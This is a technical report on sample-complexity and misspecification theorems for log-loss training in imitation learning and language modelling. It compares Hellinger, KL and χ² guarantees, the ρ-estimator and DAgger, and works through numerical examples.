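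If the demonstrator is deterministic, Foster and colleagues' combined bound is 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n. On a 100-point scale, that is 1.5 points, regardless of reply length. The older argument, ignoring constants, gives a bound of 18 points at 100 tokens and no useful bound beyond about 540 tokens.

A large network with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. By this count, guaranteeing a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 takes about 2.2 trillion sequences. Foster and colleagues also give a version for infinite classes that depends on how many representative models are needed to approximate every model's log-probabilities on whole sequences. This number can be much smaller than the number of parameter settings, but the theorem doesn't give its size for a real network.

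### Where the length can come back

One way sequence length can enter the bound is through log|Π|. If a model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, its class need not grow with the length. If it has separate parameters at each position, the class sizes multiply, so their logarithms add. With a million candidates at each of 100 positions, log|Π| is about 1,380, compared with 14 for a single class of a million shared across positions, and the bound in the example rises from 0.0037 to 0.28.

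Even with shared parameters, longer tasks may require a larger model class to contain the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues give the example of closing nested brackets in the right order, which takes more capacity for longer strings. A finite grid of models must also be finer to approximate long sequences well, though this usually adds only a term logarithmic in the length.

The sequence length H can also enter the bound through the payoff range R, which equals H if each token can earn one point. The bound on lost payoff then grows linearly with H but stays constant as a share of the maximum payoff.

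Most text comes from a stochastic demonstrator, since people given the same prompt write different things. For such demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove a bound whose main term is √(6σ² · Hel²), plus a term that is roughly R · Hel² up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the average squared change in expected payoff from each choice the demonstrator makes, summed over the sequence. A choice between "big" and "large" that doesn't affect the expected payoff adds nothing to σ². Although the sum has H terms, it never exceeds the variance of the total payoff, so it is at most R².

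Because of the square root, four times as much data only halves the main term here, whereas it cuts the bound for a deterministic demonstrator to a quarter. Suppose the demonstrator's first action is a coin flip that decides whether the whole sequence earns H points or none. After n sequences, you know the coin's bias to within about 1/√n, so your copy's expected total may be off by about H/√n points. Keeping this error below a fixed number of points takes on the order of H² sequences. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even with online labels. If no single choice changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, about H sequences are enough.

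The bounds on the loss in payoff, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors and keeping the class size per position fixed, are:

| Parameters | Payoff range | Deterministic demonstrator | Stochastic demonstrator, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across positions | Fixed | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Shared across positions | H | H/n | H/√n |
| Separate at each position | Fixed | H/n | √(H/n) |
| Separate at each position | H | H²/n | H · √(H/n) |

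### When labels on the learner's own states help

Learning from recordings alone can avoid the factor of H², and Foster and colleagues prove that DAgger has no general advantage over it when the class contains the demonstrator. For every n and H, they give a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate demonstrators. Each step earns up to one point, and any algorithm falls short of one of the demonstrators by at least a constant times H/n points on average. This bound holds even if the learner can ask for labels during its own rollouts. Recoverability does not remove it either, since one wrong action in this problem loses at most one point.

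A rare state can produce such a bound. Suppose each sequence starts in the rare state with probability 1/n and in an ordinary state otherwise, and never leaves its starting state. The two demonstrators act differently only in the rare state. The rare state is absent from all n training sequences with probability about 37%, and the learner then has to guess. A wrong guess loses H points whenever the rare state comes up later, so the average loss is about 0.18 · H/n. The learner's actions can't take it to the rare state, so it can't request the label it needs. A language model would face the same difficulty with a rare kind of prompt.

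*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already shown that algorithms like DAgger cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. But these results only rule out an advantage that holds for every class, and Foster and colleagues describe several cases in which interaction helps.

If each position has its own parameters, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces the payoff range R in the bound with μ, which can be far smaller. Interaction can also help when the demonstrator does something very complicated that is easy to correct afterwards. In a two-step example, behaviour cloning has to learn a complicated first action, which can require arbitrarily many sequences. DAgger skips the first action and learns the simple correction at the second step. In another example, the learner can identify which demonstrator it is copying by visiting a state that the demonstrator never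 visits. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state needs only a few episodes, but DAgger does no better than behaviour cloning because it doesn't seek out such states.

The comparison also depends on how the data is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole recorded sequences, each containing H labels, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the cost of labelling individual states. The 2024 paper constructs a problem in which some recorded sequences plus at most three interactive labels bring the learner within H/2 points of the demonstrator, at a lower cost than either kind of data alone.

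### If the demonstrator is outside the class

The proof for log-loss compares every wrong candidate with P. Training can select a wrong candidate only if it gives the recorded sequences at least as much probability as P does, and this becomes exponentially unlikely as n grows. If P is not among the candidates, the wrong models are compared only with each other. The square root of the likelihood ratio between two wrong models can have an average above 1, so the exponential bound no longer follows.

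Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls the assumption that the model class contains the truth "generally far too strict". He describes a linear controller that learned to drive in a video game from recordings of a person. It left the road three or four times per lap, even though its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, and more recordings didn't fix this. DAgger soon reduced the failures to nearly zero with the same number of labelled examples. A linear function of the screen image probably cannot reproduce human steering exactly, which would explain why more recordings didn't help. However, the comparison doesn't test the theorem of Foster and colleagues, because the controller was a linear regression, not a model trained with log-loss.

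Spencer and colleagues make the same distinction. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning recovers the demonstrator if it is in the class. They argue that if the demonstrator is outside the class and never visits some states the learner can reach, a loss of order H² · L is unavoidable without interaction. In an intermediate case, the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, and the loss from behaviour cloning is at most H · C · μ · L. They propose using a simulator to remove the factor C without asking the demonstrator for more labels.

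A recent guarantee for next-token prediction does without the assumption. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, consider n independent sequences in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. They bound the expected gap between the test loss and the training loss per token by a constant times

√(τ · I / (2nH))

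Here I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, in effect how much the model retains about its particular training set. τ is larger when the process depends on its past values for longer. The constant grows with the context length and the size of the model's possible outputs.

In this bound, every token counts as data, so for fixed τ and I, longer sequences reduce the gap per token. The gap over the whole sequence is H times larger, so it grows as √H. Increasing the sequence length from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens halves the bound per token and doubles it per sequence.

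The bound compares two losses of the same model, so it doesn't limit the model's distance from P. In the earlier example of the coin flip and the comma, a model that reads only the previous token can have the same loss on training and test data and still have a sequence-level KL of log 2.

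## Theorems on misspecified models: how log-loss can pick the worse one

When no candidate in the model class matches the demonstrator, more data cannot close the gap. A reasonable goal is then to do nearly as well as the best candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues study how near training comes to this goal, and look for guarantees of the form

Hel²(P, Q) ≤ C · min Hel²(P, Q′) + estimation error

Here Q is the trained model, C is the approximation ratio, the minimum is over all candidates Q′ in the class, and the estimation error goes to zero as data grow. If C is 1, a model trained on unlimited data is as close to the demonstrator as any candidate. If C is 100 and the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001, the trained model's could be 0.01. For log-loss, C grows at least in proportion to the sequence length H, even with unlimited data.

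### Two models and three prompts

The proof uses only two candidates and three prompts. The paper doesn't give specific values, so the figures below are this report's own calculations based on the paper's construction.

Each reply has H = 100 tokens, and each token is "yes" or "no". The demonstrator's reply depends only on whether the prompt is common, occasional or rare.

| Prompt | Probability | Demonstrator | Model a | Model b |
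|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 93.08% | all "yes" | all "yes" | all "yes" |
| Occasional | 6.91% | all "yes" | all "yes" | first token "no" with probability 1/5, the rest "yes" |
| Rare | 0.01% | all "no" | each token "no" with probability 1/1000, otherwise "yes" | all "no" |

W denotes the 1000 in the last row. The construction makes the occasional prompt H · log W times as likely as the rare one, or 691 times as likely here.

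Model a gets almost every rare prompt wrong and everything else right, so 0.01% of its replies are wrong. Model b gets a fifth of the occasional prompts wrong, so 1.4% of its replies are wrong, 138 times as many as for model a.

Log-loss ranks the two models in the opposite order. On a rare prompt, model a gives the correct token a probability of 1/1000 100 times per reply. Each time adds 6.9 nats, for a total of 691 nats per rare reply, or 0.069 nats averaged over all prompts. Model b's only error is to give a correct first token probability 4/5 instead of 1, which adds 0.22 nats on the occasional prompts where it happens and 0.015 nats on average.

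| | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.0146 |
| Sequence-level KL | 0.069 nats | 0.015 nats |

Training therefore selects model b.

Log-loss adds 6.9 nats for each token of a reply that model a gets wrong, but the reply counts as one failure regardless of its length. Longer replies therefore raise model a's KL without making it fail more often. If only the reply length H varies, and the prompts and their probabilities stay fixed, model b's KL stays at 0.01541 nats because its only error is at the first token. Model a's KL is 0.01520 nats at H = 22 and 0.01589 nats at H = 23. Training therefore selects model a for replies of up to 22 tokens and model b for longer ones, so the share of wrong replies jumps from 0.01% to 1.4% at 23 tokens.

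Rare behaviours usually contribute little to a sequence-level KL. Here the rare prompt has a weight of only one in ten thousand, but 691 nats per reply is large enough to offset that small weight.

More data makes training less likely to select model a, the better model. With 1,000 training sequences, the rare prompt is absent 90% of the time, and training selects model a whenever it is absent. With 10,000 sequences, it is absent 37% of the time. With 80,000, the smallest number for which the paper's proposition holds at this rarity, training selects model a only if the rare prompt appears at most once, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

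Model b is worse if one wrong token spoils a reply. But each of its wrong replies contains only one wrong token, compared with about 100 for model a. On average, model a produces 0.010 wrong tokens per reply and model b 0.014, so they are close by this measure. With the prompts held fixed, model b has fewer wrong tokens once replies reach 139 tokens. The large gap appears only when you compare distributions over whole replies, which is one reason to ask whether the growth with H comes from the choice of distance.

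### How much worse the selected model can be

In the construction, model b has H · log W / 5 times as many wrong replies as model a, and this ratio has no upper limit if W can be arbitrarily large. Rohatgi and colleagues show this by choosing W so that every prompt other than the rare one is the occasional one. With H = 100 and the rare prompt still at 0.01%, W must be about 3 × 10⁴³. Model a then has a KL of 1.0 nats and model b has one of 0.22 nats, so training selects model b, and 20% of its replies are wrong. If model a gave "no" a probability of exactly zero, a single rare prompt in the training set would make model a's log-loss infinite.

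An upper bound therefore needs a limit on W. The condition is that at every prefix, the demonstrator's probability for any token is at most W times the probability that any candidate gives it. Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest log-loss on n sequences satisfies, up to a constant factor,

Hel²(P, Q) ≤ [log(|Π|/δ) + log W · log(1/δ)] / n + (H · log W / δ) · min Hel²(P, Q′)

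where |Π| is again the number of candidates.

The proof shows where H and log W come from. The trained model's log-loss on the training data is no higher than the best candidate's. Given this, adapting the argument for well-specified classes shows that the trained model's squared Hellinger distance is at most an estimation error plus twice the average amount by which the best candidate's log-loss exceeds the demonstrator's. The rest of the proof bounds this excess.

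At a single position, the KL between the demonstrator's and the best candidate's next-token distributions is at most (4 + log W) times their squared Hellinger distance, which gives the factor log W. The factor H comes from summing over the H positions, because the mismatch at each one can be as large as the mismatch between the whole sequences, up to a constant factor. For model a on the rare prompt, an extreme case, the squared Hellinger distance is 1.94 at each position and sums to 194, while the squared distance between the whole replies cannot exceed 2.

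Ordinary softmax models satisfy the condition on W because they never give a token probability zero. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and logits between −10 and 10, log W is at most about 29, so H · log W is up to about 29,000 for sequences of 1,000 tokens. At that value, even ignoring the constants and the factor 1/δ, the bound is informative only if the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance is below about 0.00007.

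With unlimited data, the possible loss in payoff is proportional to C if the demonstrator is deterministic, and to √C in general.

### Bad luck with a rare prompt

The factor 1/δ in the bound is unusual. Theorems of this kind normally depend on the failure probability δ only through log(1/δ), so making δ much smaller loosens the bound only slightly. Rohatgi and colleagues use a variant of the same example to prove that the 1/δ dependence is unavoidable for log-loss.

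If we remove the common prompt, nearly every prompt is an occasional one. We give the rare prompt probability 2δ/(H · log W), which is 0.0145% when δ = 5%. In a training set of 691 sequences, the probability that at least one has the rare prompt is 9.5%. If one does, it adds 691 nats to model a's log-loss, while all the other sequences together add about 154 nats to model b's. Training then selects model b, which gets 20% of its replies wrong, although model a gets 0.0145% wrong.

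More data would fix this particular failure. In this variant, model a's KL is 0.10 nats and model b's is 0.22, so training eventually selects model a. The paper also proves a version of the upper bound without the factor 1/δ, but the estimation error in that version has an extra factor of H.

Cross-validation removes 1/δ without that drawback. It splits the data into parts, trains a separate model with log-loss on each of several parts, and uses the remaining data to choose among the models. Each model has at least an even chance of being good, so with eight of them the probability that all are bad is at most 1 in 256. The choice must not use log-loss, which could again favour a worse model. It uses a robust comparison, described below, that takes little compute when there are only a few models. The approximation ratio is then of order H · log W.

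### The earlier guarantee in χ²

Foster and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for misspecified classes that contains neither H nor W. As Rohatgi and colleagues quote it, the model with the lowest log-loss satisfies, up to a constant,

Hel²(P, Q) ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n + min χ²(P‖Q′)

The χ² divergence is the sum over sequences of P(x)²/Q′(x), minus 1. Dividing by Q′ makes it very sensitive to sequences to which the model assigns far too little probability.

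This guarantee is compatible with the example. Model a has a χ² of about 10²⁹⁶, because it gives the correct reply to a rare prompt a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. Model b has the minimum χ², 0.017, and its squared Hellinger distance of 0.0146 is within the bound. Training finds a model about as good as the best candidate by χ², but that candidate gives 138 times as many wrong replies as model a.

The guarantee is often uninformative for long sequences, because χ² can grow exponentially with length. If the tokens are independent, the quantities 1 + χ² multiply from position to position. The demonstrator from an earlier section picks "big" or "large" with equal probability. If the model picks "big" nine times in ten, each such choice multiplies 1 + χ² by 2.8, and twenty of them bring χ² to about 750 million. Even if each token contributes a χ² of only 0.001, the total passes 2 after about 1,100 tokens.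 The bound is then vacuous, because the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. A candidate that gives zero probability to anything in the data has an infinite χ², however rare the event.

The argument fails even if W is limited, because using the token ratios to convert a small Hellinger distance into a small χ² can introduce a factor of W^H, which is 10³⁰⁰ in the example. The proof of the newer bound has to work position by position to get H · log W instead.

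### A method that does not degrade with length

The training data contain enough information to choose model a. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a method from the statisticians Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart. It compares candidates in pairs. For a training sequence x, let r be the ratio Q(x)/Q′(x) of the probabilities that candidate Q and its rival Q′ give to the whole sequence. The sequence then adds

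τ(r) = (1 − √r) / (1 + √r)

to the score of Q against Q′. The value is 0 if both models give the sequence the same probability, approaches 1 if Q gives it far less, and approaches −1 if Q gives it far more. A low score is good. For each candidate, find the rival against which its total over the training set is highest. The ρ-estimator selects the candidate for which this worst total is lowest.

In a training set of 80,000 sequences from the original example, about 8 have the rare prompt and 5,526 the occasional one. In the comparison with model b, each rare sequence adds 1 to model a's score, which is the most any failure can add, however long the reply. Each occasional sequence subtracts 0.056, because model a gives the correct reply probability 1 and model b gives it 4/5. Model a's total is about 8 − 308 = −300 and model b's is about +300, so the ρ-estimator selects model a, which has the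 lower score.

Replacing τ with the negative logarithm would turn the score into the difference between the two log-losses, and the method into ordinary log-loss training. The method differs from log-loss training because it caps each sequence's contribution to the score. The cap also makes the average score over a finite sample reliable when no candidate is correct, which was the step that failed for log-loss in that case.

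The resulting guarantee has an approximation ratio that depends on neither H nor W. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Hel²(P, Q) ≤ 68 · min Hel²(P, Q′) + 192√2 · log(4|Π|/δ) / n

The constants from the paper's proof are large. The bound is uninformative unless the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance is below 0.03. With a million candidates, 10,000 sequences and δ = 1%, its estimation error term alone is 0.54, compared with the bound of 0.0037 for log-loss in a well-specified class. The method may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

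The greater difficulty is computation. You can compare every pair when there are only a handful of candidates, but a neural network has a continuum of parameter settings, so training would have to search for the best setting while also searching for that setting's strongest rival. The score also depends on the product of all H token ratios inside τ, so it does not split into a sum over tokens as log-loss does. Rohatgi and colleagues call the method impractical compared with log-loss and use it as a benchmark for what can be achieved with the data.

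### What the demonstrator's own probabilities add

In distillation, developers can use the large model's probabilities to change the loss in ways that ordinary text does not permit.

One change is to mix a little of the demonstrator's probability into the candidate's at every token and take the log-loss of the mixture. If the demonstrator's share is λ, the demonstrator's probability is at most 1/λ times the mixture's. The bound on the trained model then holds without a condition on W, with log W replaced by a term of order log(Hn). With λ = 1/(H²n), H = 100 and n = 80,000, a token that a candidate gives probability zero adds about 20 nats to the loss instead of making it infinite.

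With this mixture, training still selects model b in the example. Model a already gives every correct token a probability of at least 1/1000, so mixing in one part in 800 million has almost no effect.

Mixing at the level of whole sequences does change which model training selects. This loss uses the logarithm of the average of the demonstrator's and the candidate's probabilities for the entire reply. A reply to which the candidate assigns zero probability then adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, once. Averaged over prompts, model a's loss is 0.00007 nats and model b's is 0.0073, so training selects model a. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this loss has a constant approximation ratio, like the ρ-estimator, but it doesn't require a search for a rival model. They still expect it to be somewhat impractical because they know of no efficient way to minimise it, even for simple models.

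### The barrier for losses summed over tokens

Log-loss is convenient because it is a sum of terms for single tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, no other loss of this form avoids the growth with H.

To cover every such loss at once, they define an iterative learner, which fixes the model's behaviour one position at a time, in order. Its choice at each position can depend on the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to that point, as if data were unlimited, and on its own earlier choices. It has no information about the demonstrator's later tokens, and it cannot revise earlier choices.

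In the hard problem for such a learner, the demonstrator answers every prompt with the same secret string of H coin flips. The prompts are random strings of H bits. At each position, the learner has to choose a guess at the entire secret string, and the model copies its next token from that guess. If the prompt is identical to the guess, the model writes an error symbol instead.

A model that uses the true secret string as its guess at every position fails on one prompt out of 2^H. The learner can't find this model because at position 1 it has seen only one bit of the secret, so it guesses the rest at random. Each new bit contradicts the current guess with probability one half, and the learner then needs a new guess for the later positions. The earlier positions keep the old guess, so its flaw remains. A learner that changes its guess only when a bit contradicts it uses (H + 1)/2 different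 guesses on average, and its model fails on that many prompts. At H = 100, that is about 50 failing prompts, when one was possible. The paper proves a ratio of at least H/8 for every iterative learner, including some interactive ones that query the demonstrator position by position.

One caveat for language models is that the theorem's natural setting is a class with separate parameters at each position, whereas transformers share parameters across positions. If all positions in the secret-string problem had to share one guess, a learner that added up its errors over the whole reply would find the secret, because any other guess would produce a wrong token on nearly every prompt.

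The misspecification is also tiny. The best model fails on a fraction 2^(−H) of prompts, which is 8 × 10⁻³¹ at H = 100. Even a failure rate fifty times higher would be far too rare to observe. The paper acknowledges this weakness and leaves a stronger construction as an open question.

The example with models a and b has neither limitation, since its candidates are complete models and the failure rates are large enough to measure. Although it is a result about log-loss, it also shows why other token losses may not help. If you apply the bounded score τ to each token separately and add up the results, a rare reply adds about 0.94 to model a's score 100 times, and the method selects model b again. The bound on τ prevents this only when the whole reply counts as one observation.

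### Limits for efficient algorithms

Unlike log-loss, the ρ-estimator has an approximation ratio that doesn't grow with H, but it lacks log-loss's speed. Whether another algorithm could be fast and also avoid this growth depends on the model class, so Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple one, the autoregressive linear model. A fixed function turns each prefix and possible next token into d numbers, called features. The model scores each token by a weighted sum of its features, using trained weights, and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. This resembles a language model in which only the last layer is trainable. For these models, log-loss training is a convex problem that gradient methods solve efficiently. Combined with the cross-validation step, it reaches an approximation ratio of order H if the scores and the vocabulary size are bounded.

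No efficient algorithm can do dramatically better, assuming that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. In this problem, someone picks a secret subset of the positions in an m-bit string. You see random strings, each labelled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but noise flips a quarter of the labels. The fastest known method for finding the subset takes time 2^(O(m/log m)), and the proof assumes that no method is much faster.

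The reduction turns a parity problem into a text-modelling problem. The string becomes the prompt and the label becomes a reply of H tokens, each agreeing with the true parity only slightly more than half the time. If H is 10,000 and each token agrees with probability 50.5%, a majority vote over the tokens is right about 84% of the time. An efficient procedure can produce such replies from the noisy labels without access to the true parity.

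Because every token is nearly a coin flip, a linear model with bounded scores can reproduce the replies on almost all prompts, so the best candidate is close to the demonstrator. An algorithm with a small approximation ratio would therefore also produce a model close to the demonstrator. You could then recover the parity by sampling several replies from that model and taking the majority. If learning parity with noise is hard, no such algorithm can be efficient.

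The theorem rules out every approximation ratio of the form exp((log N)^(1−c)), where N is the larger of H and the number of features d, and c is any positive constant. These ratios grow more slowly than any positive power of N. With c = 1/2 and N = 10,000, the ratio is about 21. The result covers algorithms whose output is not a linear model. It also means that using a perfect log-loss optimiser as a subroutine would not help.

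The theorem does not rule out a ratio such as √H, which for 10,000 tokens would be 100 instead of 10,000, or one that depends on the number of features but not on the length. It also does not apply if the learner sees the demonstrator's probabilities, as in distillation. Like most results of this kind, it concerns the worst case, so it shows that some data are hard to learn from but doesn't show whether ordinary text is among them.

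### Learning in chunks

Treating several tokens as one unit can close part of the gap between log-loss and the ρ-estimator. For a two-token vocabulary, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that cuts each sequence into chunks of K tokens and uses a version of the ρ-estimator to fit the distribution of each chunk given everything before it. The approximation ratio is constant within a chunk, but the errors of the H/K chunks add up, so the ratio for the whole sequence is of order H/K.

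In the two-model example, with chunks of ten tokens, a rare reply adds about 10 to model a's score instead of 94. Averaged over the training set, rare replies add 0.0010 per sequence and the occasional prompts subtract 0.0038, so model a again scores better.

The gain is expensive. For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial in the sequence length, and with K = H^(1/3) the algorithm reaches a ratio of order H^(2/3) in time of roughly exp(H^(2/3)). But the amount of data it requires is

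(2^(B² + K) · H / ε)^(O(B²K))

up to a logarithmic factor, where B limits the size of the features and weights and ε is the extra error allowed. The paper does not give the constant in the exponent. If it were 1, then with B = 1, chunks of ten tokens, sequences of 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the formula would call for about 10⁷³ sequences.

The idea of chunks may be more useful than the algorithm. The paper notes that chunking resembles tokenization. Robotics researchers already train models to predict several actions at a time. The theorem gives one possible reason this could help, although those systems do not use the ρ-estimator.

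### Whether small misspecification describes language

Every guarantee in the paper compares the trained model's distance from the data distribution with the best candidate's, both measured over whole sequences. The authors doubt that this comparison, which they call additive misspecification, is meaningful for training language models, and ask for other notions of misspecification that would allow guarantees even when the best candidate's distance is large.

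Suppose the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the data at every token, whatever the prefix. Over whole sequences, the squared distance is 0.10 at 100 tokens, 0.79 at 1,000 and 1.99 at 10,000, where the maximum is 2. At 10,000 tokens, even an approximation ratio of 1 would guarantee almost nothing. The ρ-estimator's ratio of 68 already makes its bound useless at 100 tokens. The theorems limit a model's behaviour on long texts only if the class contains a model that is almost exact over the entire text, and there is no reason to expect this for human writing.

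A large distance over whole sequences need not mean bad behaviour, either. The paper notes that these distances may be too pessimistic if the payoff has a known structure, since they account for every possible payoff at once. For example, models that predict tokens can control a robot only if its continuous actions, such as steering angles, are first rounded to a finite set of values. More data does not remove the rounding error. If the demonstrator never steers at exactly one of the rounded angles, the learner and the demonstrator never produce the same sequence, so the total variation distance between them is 1, even though the car may still follow almost the same path.

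In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) measure this error as the distance between each rounded action and the original. They prove that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with sequence length if two conditions hold. The physical system must be stable, so that small differences in action lead to small differences in position, and the rounded policy must be smooth, so that nearby positions lead to similar distributions over actions. Even if a learned rounding scheme has small errors on the demonstrator's own data, it can violate the smoothness condition, and the loss can then be large.

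Text has no obvious equivalent of the distance between two steering angles. Changing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it, so a similar theorem for language would first need a way to measure which differences between texts matter.

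## Theorems that measure the error in KL or by limited tests

Log-loss has an approximation ratio of order H when candidates are ranked by squared Hellinger distance. If they are ranked by KL instead, training on unlimited data always selects the best candidate, because minimising log-loss is the same as minimising KL. Xu and colleagues prove that this remains nearly true with finite data, at any sequence length. Other theorems bound how well a small program could distinguish a short stretch of the model's text from one in the data, rather than comparing whole sequences.

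### The guarantee in KL

The theorem uses the earlier condition on W, the limit on how many times larger the demonstrator's probability for a token can be than a candidate's, and writes G for log W. If the models share their parameters across positions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model with the lowest log-loss on n sequences satisfies

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (1 + ε) · min KL(P‖Q′) + c · [(1 + ε)² / ε] · (HG + 1) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

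You can choose any ε between 0 and 1, and c is an unspecified constant. The factor on the best candidate's KL does not depend on H, but the second term, the estimation error, grows linearly with H. A smaller ε requires more data, because the estimation error is 2.7 times as large at ε = 10% as at 50%, and 23 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

Assume a million candidates, sequences of 100 tokens, W = 1000, δ = 1%, ε = 50% and c = 1. With 10,000 training sequences, the estimation error is 5.7 nats, which is too large to support any useful conclusion about behaviour. Reducing it to 0.02 nats requires 2.9 million sequences. In the well-specified case, 10,000 sequences were enough for a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0037.

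If each position has its own parameters, log|Π| becomes log(H · |Π₀|), where Π₀ is the set of candidates for one position. With a million candidates per position and H = 100, the logarithmic factor rises only from 18.4 to 23.0.

### How the proof works

Both the prefixes in the training data and the tokens that follow them are random, and the proof deals with them in turn.

The argument first treats the prefixes as fixed. For a recorded token, let Y be the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the candidate's. The average of Y is the candidate's KL at that prefix, and its variance is at most (4 + 4G) times this average. The training losses of candidates close to the demonstrator therefore fluctuate little. By Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expectation, the trained model's KL exceeds the best candidate's by roughly the square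 root of KL · G · log(|Π|/δ)/n, plus a smaller term of order 1/n. The inequality 2√(xy) ≤ εx + y/ε splits that square root into ε times the best candidate's KL and a term of order 1/(εn), which gives the factor 1 + ε.

The recorded prefixes are also only a sample of the possible prefixes. At each prefix, a candidate's KL lies between 0 and G. At any one position, the true average KL is therefore at most (1 + ε) times the average over the recorded prefixes, plus a term of order G · log(|Π|/δ)/(εn). Summing these terms over H positions gives the factor HG. By the chain rule, the true averages sum to the sequence-level KL.

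### Why the factor cannot be exactly 1

Xu and colleagues also prove that no learner can remove the ε and keep an estimation error of order 1/n with high probability. In their example, each sequence is a single token, like one coin toss. The two candidates give heads probability 3/4 and 1/4, while the real coin is almost fair, with a bias of 1/(10√n) toward heads or tails.

A coin is tossed 10,000 times, and its probability of heads is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Any learner picks the worse candidate at least a third of the time for at least one of these two probabilities. This mistake adds 0.0022 nats to a best possible KL of 0.143, an increase of 1.5%. An ε of 2% allows for that increase, but an estimation error of order 1/n does not, since 1/n is only 0.0001 here.

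The paper proves the one-token case and extends it by repeating the construction at every position. If the model shares parameters across positions, independent repetitions would give the learner H times as many tosses to learn from. The argument still works if every token in a sequence copies the first, because the sequence then carries the information of only one toss, while the penalty for the wrong choice is H times as large.

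### Why estimation error grows with length

For a class that contains the demonstrator, a linear upper bound already follows from Foster and colleagues' bound on the squared Hellinger distance. Converting that distance to KL costs a factor of 4 plus the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which can reach HG over a whole sequence, so

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (4 + HG) · 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Xu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for separate parameters. At each position, the demonstrator follows one of |Π₀| nearly uniform distributions, each of which makes a different half of the vocabulary slightly more likely. They make the differences so small that n sequences cannot reliably identify the right distribution. Any learner then picks a wrong one at least half the time at each position, and the expected KL is at least H · G² · log|Π₀| / (64n) for G up to 1. (The theorem as stated has log|Π|,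 the size of the whole class, but the proof supports only log|Π₀|.)

Their extension to shared parameters is less convincing. They let the demonstrator change between positions but require the learner to use the same distribution at every position. The resulting KL includes the distance from the demonstrator to the best shared model, which more data would not reduce, so the argument does not isolate estimation error. The conclusion still holds because Chen and colleagues' lower bound of H/(4n) applies to a one-parameter class that contains the true distribution.

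The paper also claims an estimation error of order H² for learners that must choose from a class in which the positions depend on one another, but the proof works only if HG is at most about 4. The claim covers the case where the class contains the demonstrator, and in that case the linear upper bound above rules out growth of order H² for longer sequences.

### Whether the order-H barrier is an artefact

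Xu and colleagues call the growth in the Hellinger approximation ratio a "metric-induced artifact" and attribute it to the loose chain rule for that distance. They are right that the ratio depends on the distance, but "artifact" wrongly suggests that better measurement would remove the problem.

The ρ-estimator has a constant approximation ratio in squared Hellinger distance, so using this distance does not by itself make the ratio grow with H. The ratio grows when we select a model by log-loss but measure its error in Hellinger distance. The example with models a and b shows the difference without using any distance, since training selects a model with 1.4% wrong replies over one with 0.01%.

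The results are compatible because "best in class" refers to a different model in each. In that example, model b is best by KL and model a is best by squared Hellinger distance. Training selects model b, which has an approximation ratio of 1 by KL and 73 by squared Hellinger distance.

The two rankings can differ much more than this. Suppose the rare prompt is still 0.01% of prompts and W is still 1000, but replies have 10,000 tokens. Model a, which is wrong only on the rare prompt, then has a KL of 6.91 nats. Another model answers the rare prompt perfectly but gives the correct first token a probability of only 1/900 on every other prompt. Its KL is 6.80 nats, so log-loss selects it, although 99.9% of its replies are wrong. The KL guarantee holds, since the trained model has the lowest KL in the class, but it gives no protection here because that KL is large.

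If model a gave the correct tokens on the rare prompt zero probability, its KL would be infinite, but it would still be right 99.99% of the time. The theorem excludes such a model by bounding G, just as the upper bound of Rohatgi and colleagues does by bounding W.

According to Xu and colleagues, Yüksel and Flammarion proved a KL guarantee in 2025 that uses a different benchmark, measuring the best candidate by its total variation distance at the worst prefix of each position. A candidate that fails on a single prefix therefore scores badly, no matter how rarely that prefix occurs.

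Xu and colleagues give two reasons to prefer KL. First, developers train with log-loss, whose target is KL, so the guarantee describes what training does. Second, if the bound has to depend on length, Xu and colleagues would rather have that dependence in the estimation error, which shrinks with more data, than in the approximation ratio, which data do not affect.

Both points are fair, but the second depends on the best candidate's KL being small. The paper acknowledges that this KL typically grows with H, because a longer sequence is harder to match. If the best model in the class has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, an approximation ratio close to 1 guarantees only that the KL is at most about 10 nats at 10,000 tokens, and more data cannot lower that bound.

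### What this gives for payoffs

Pinsker's inequality converts the KL guarantee into an upper bound on lost payoff. In the original example, training with unlimited data selects model b. On a 100-point scale, the bound on model b's loss is 8.8 points, and its true loss is 1.4 points if a wrong reply scores zero. For model a, the bound is 18.6 points, although the true loss is 0.01 points.

The KL guarantee is therefore useful when the class contains a model whose KL is well below 1 nat. At an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, Pinsker's bound reaches 100 percentage points at 2,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues also caution that controlling the KL on the training distribution gives no guarantee about deployment.

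### Tests that read a few tokens at a time

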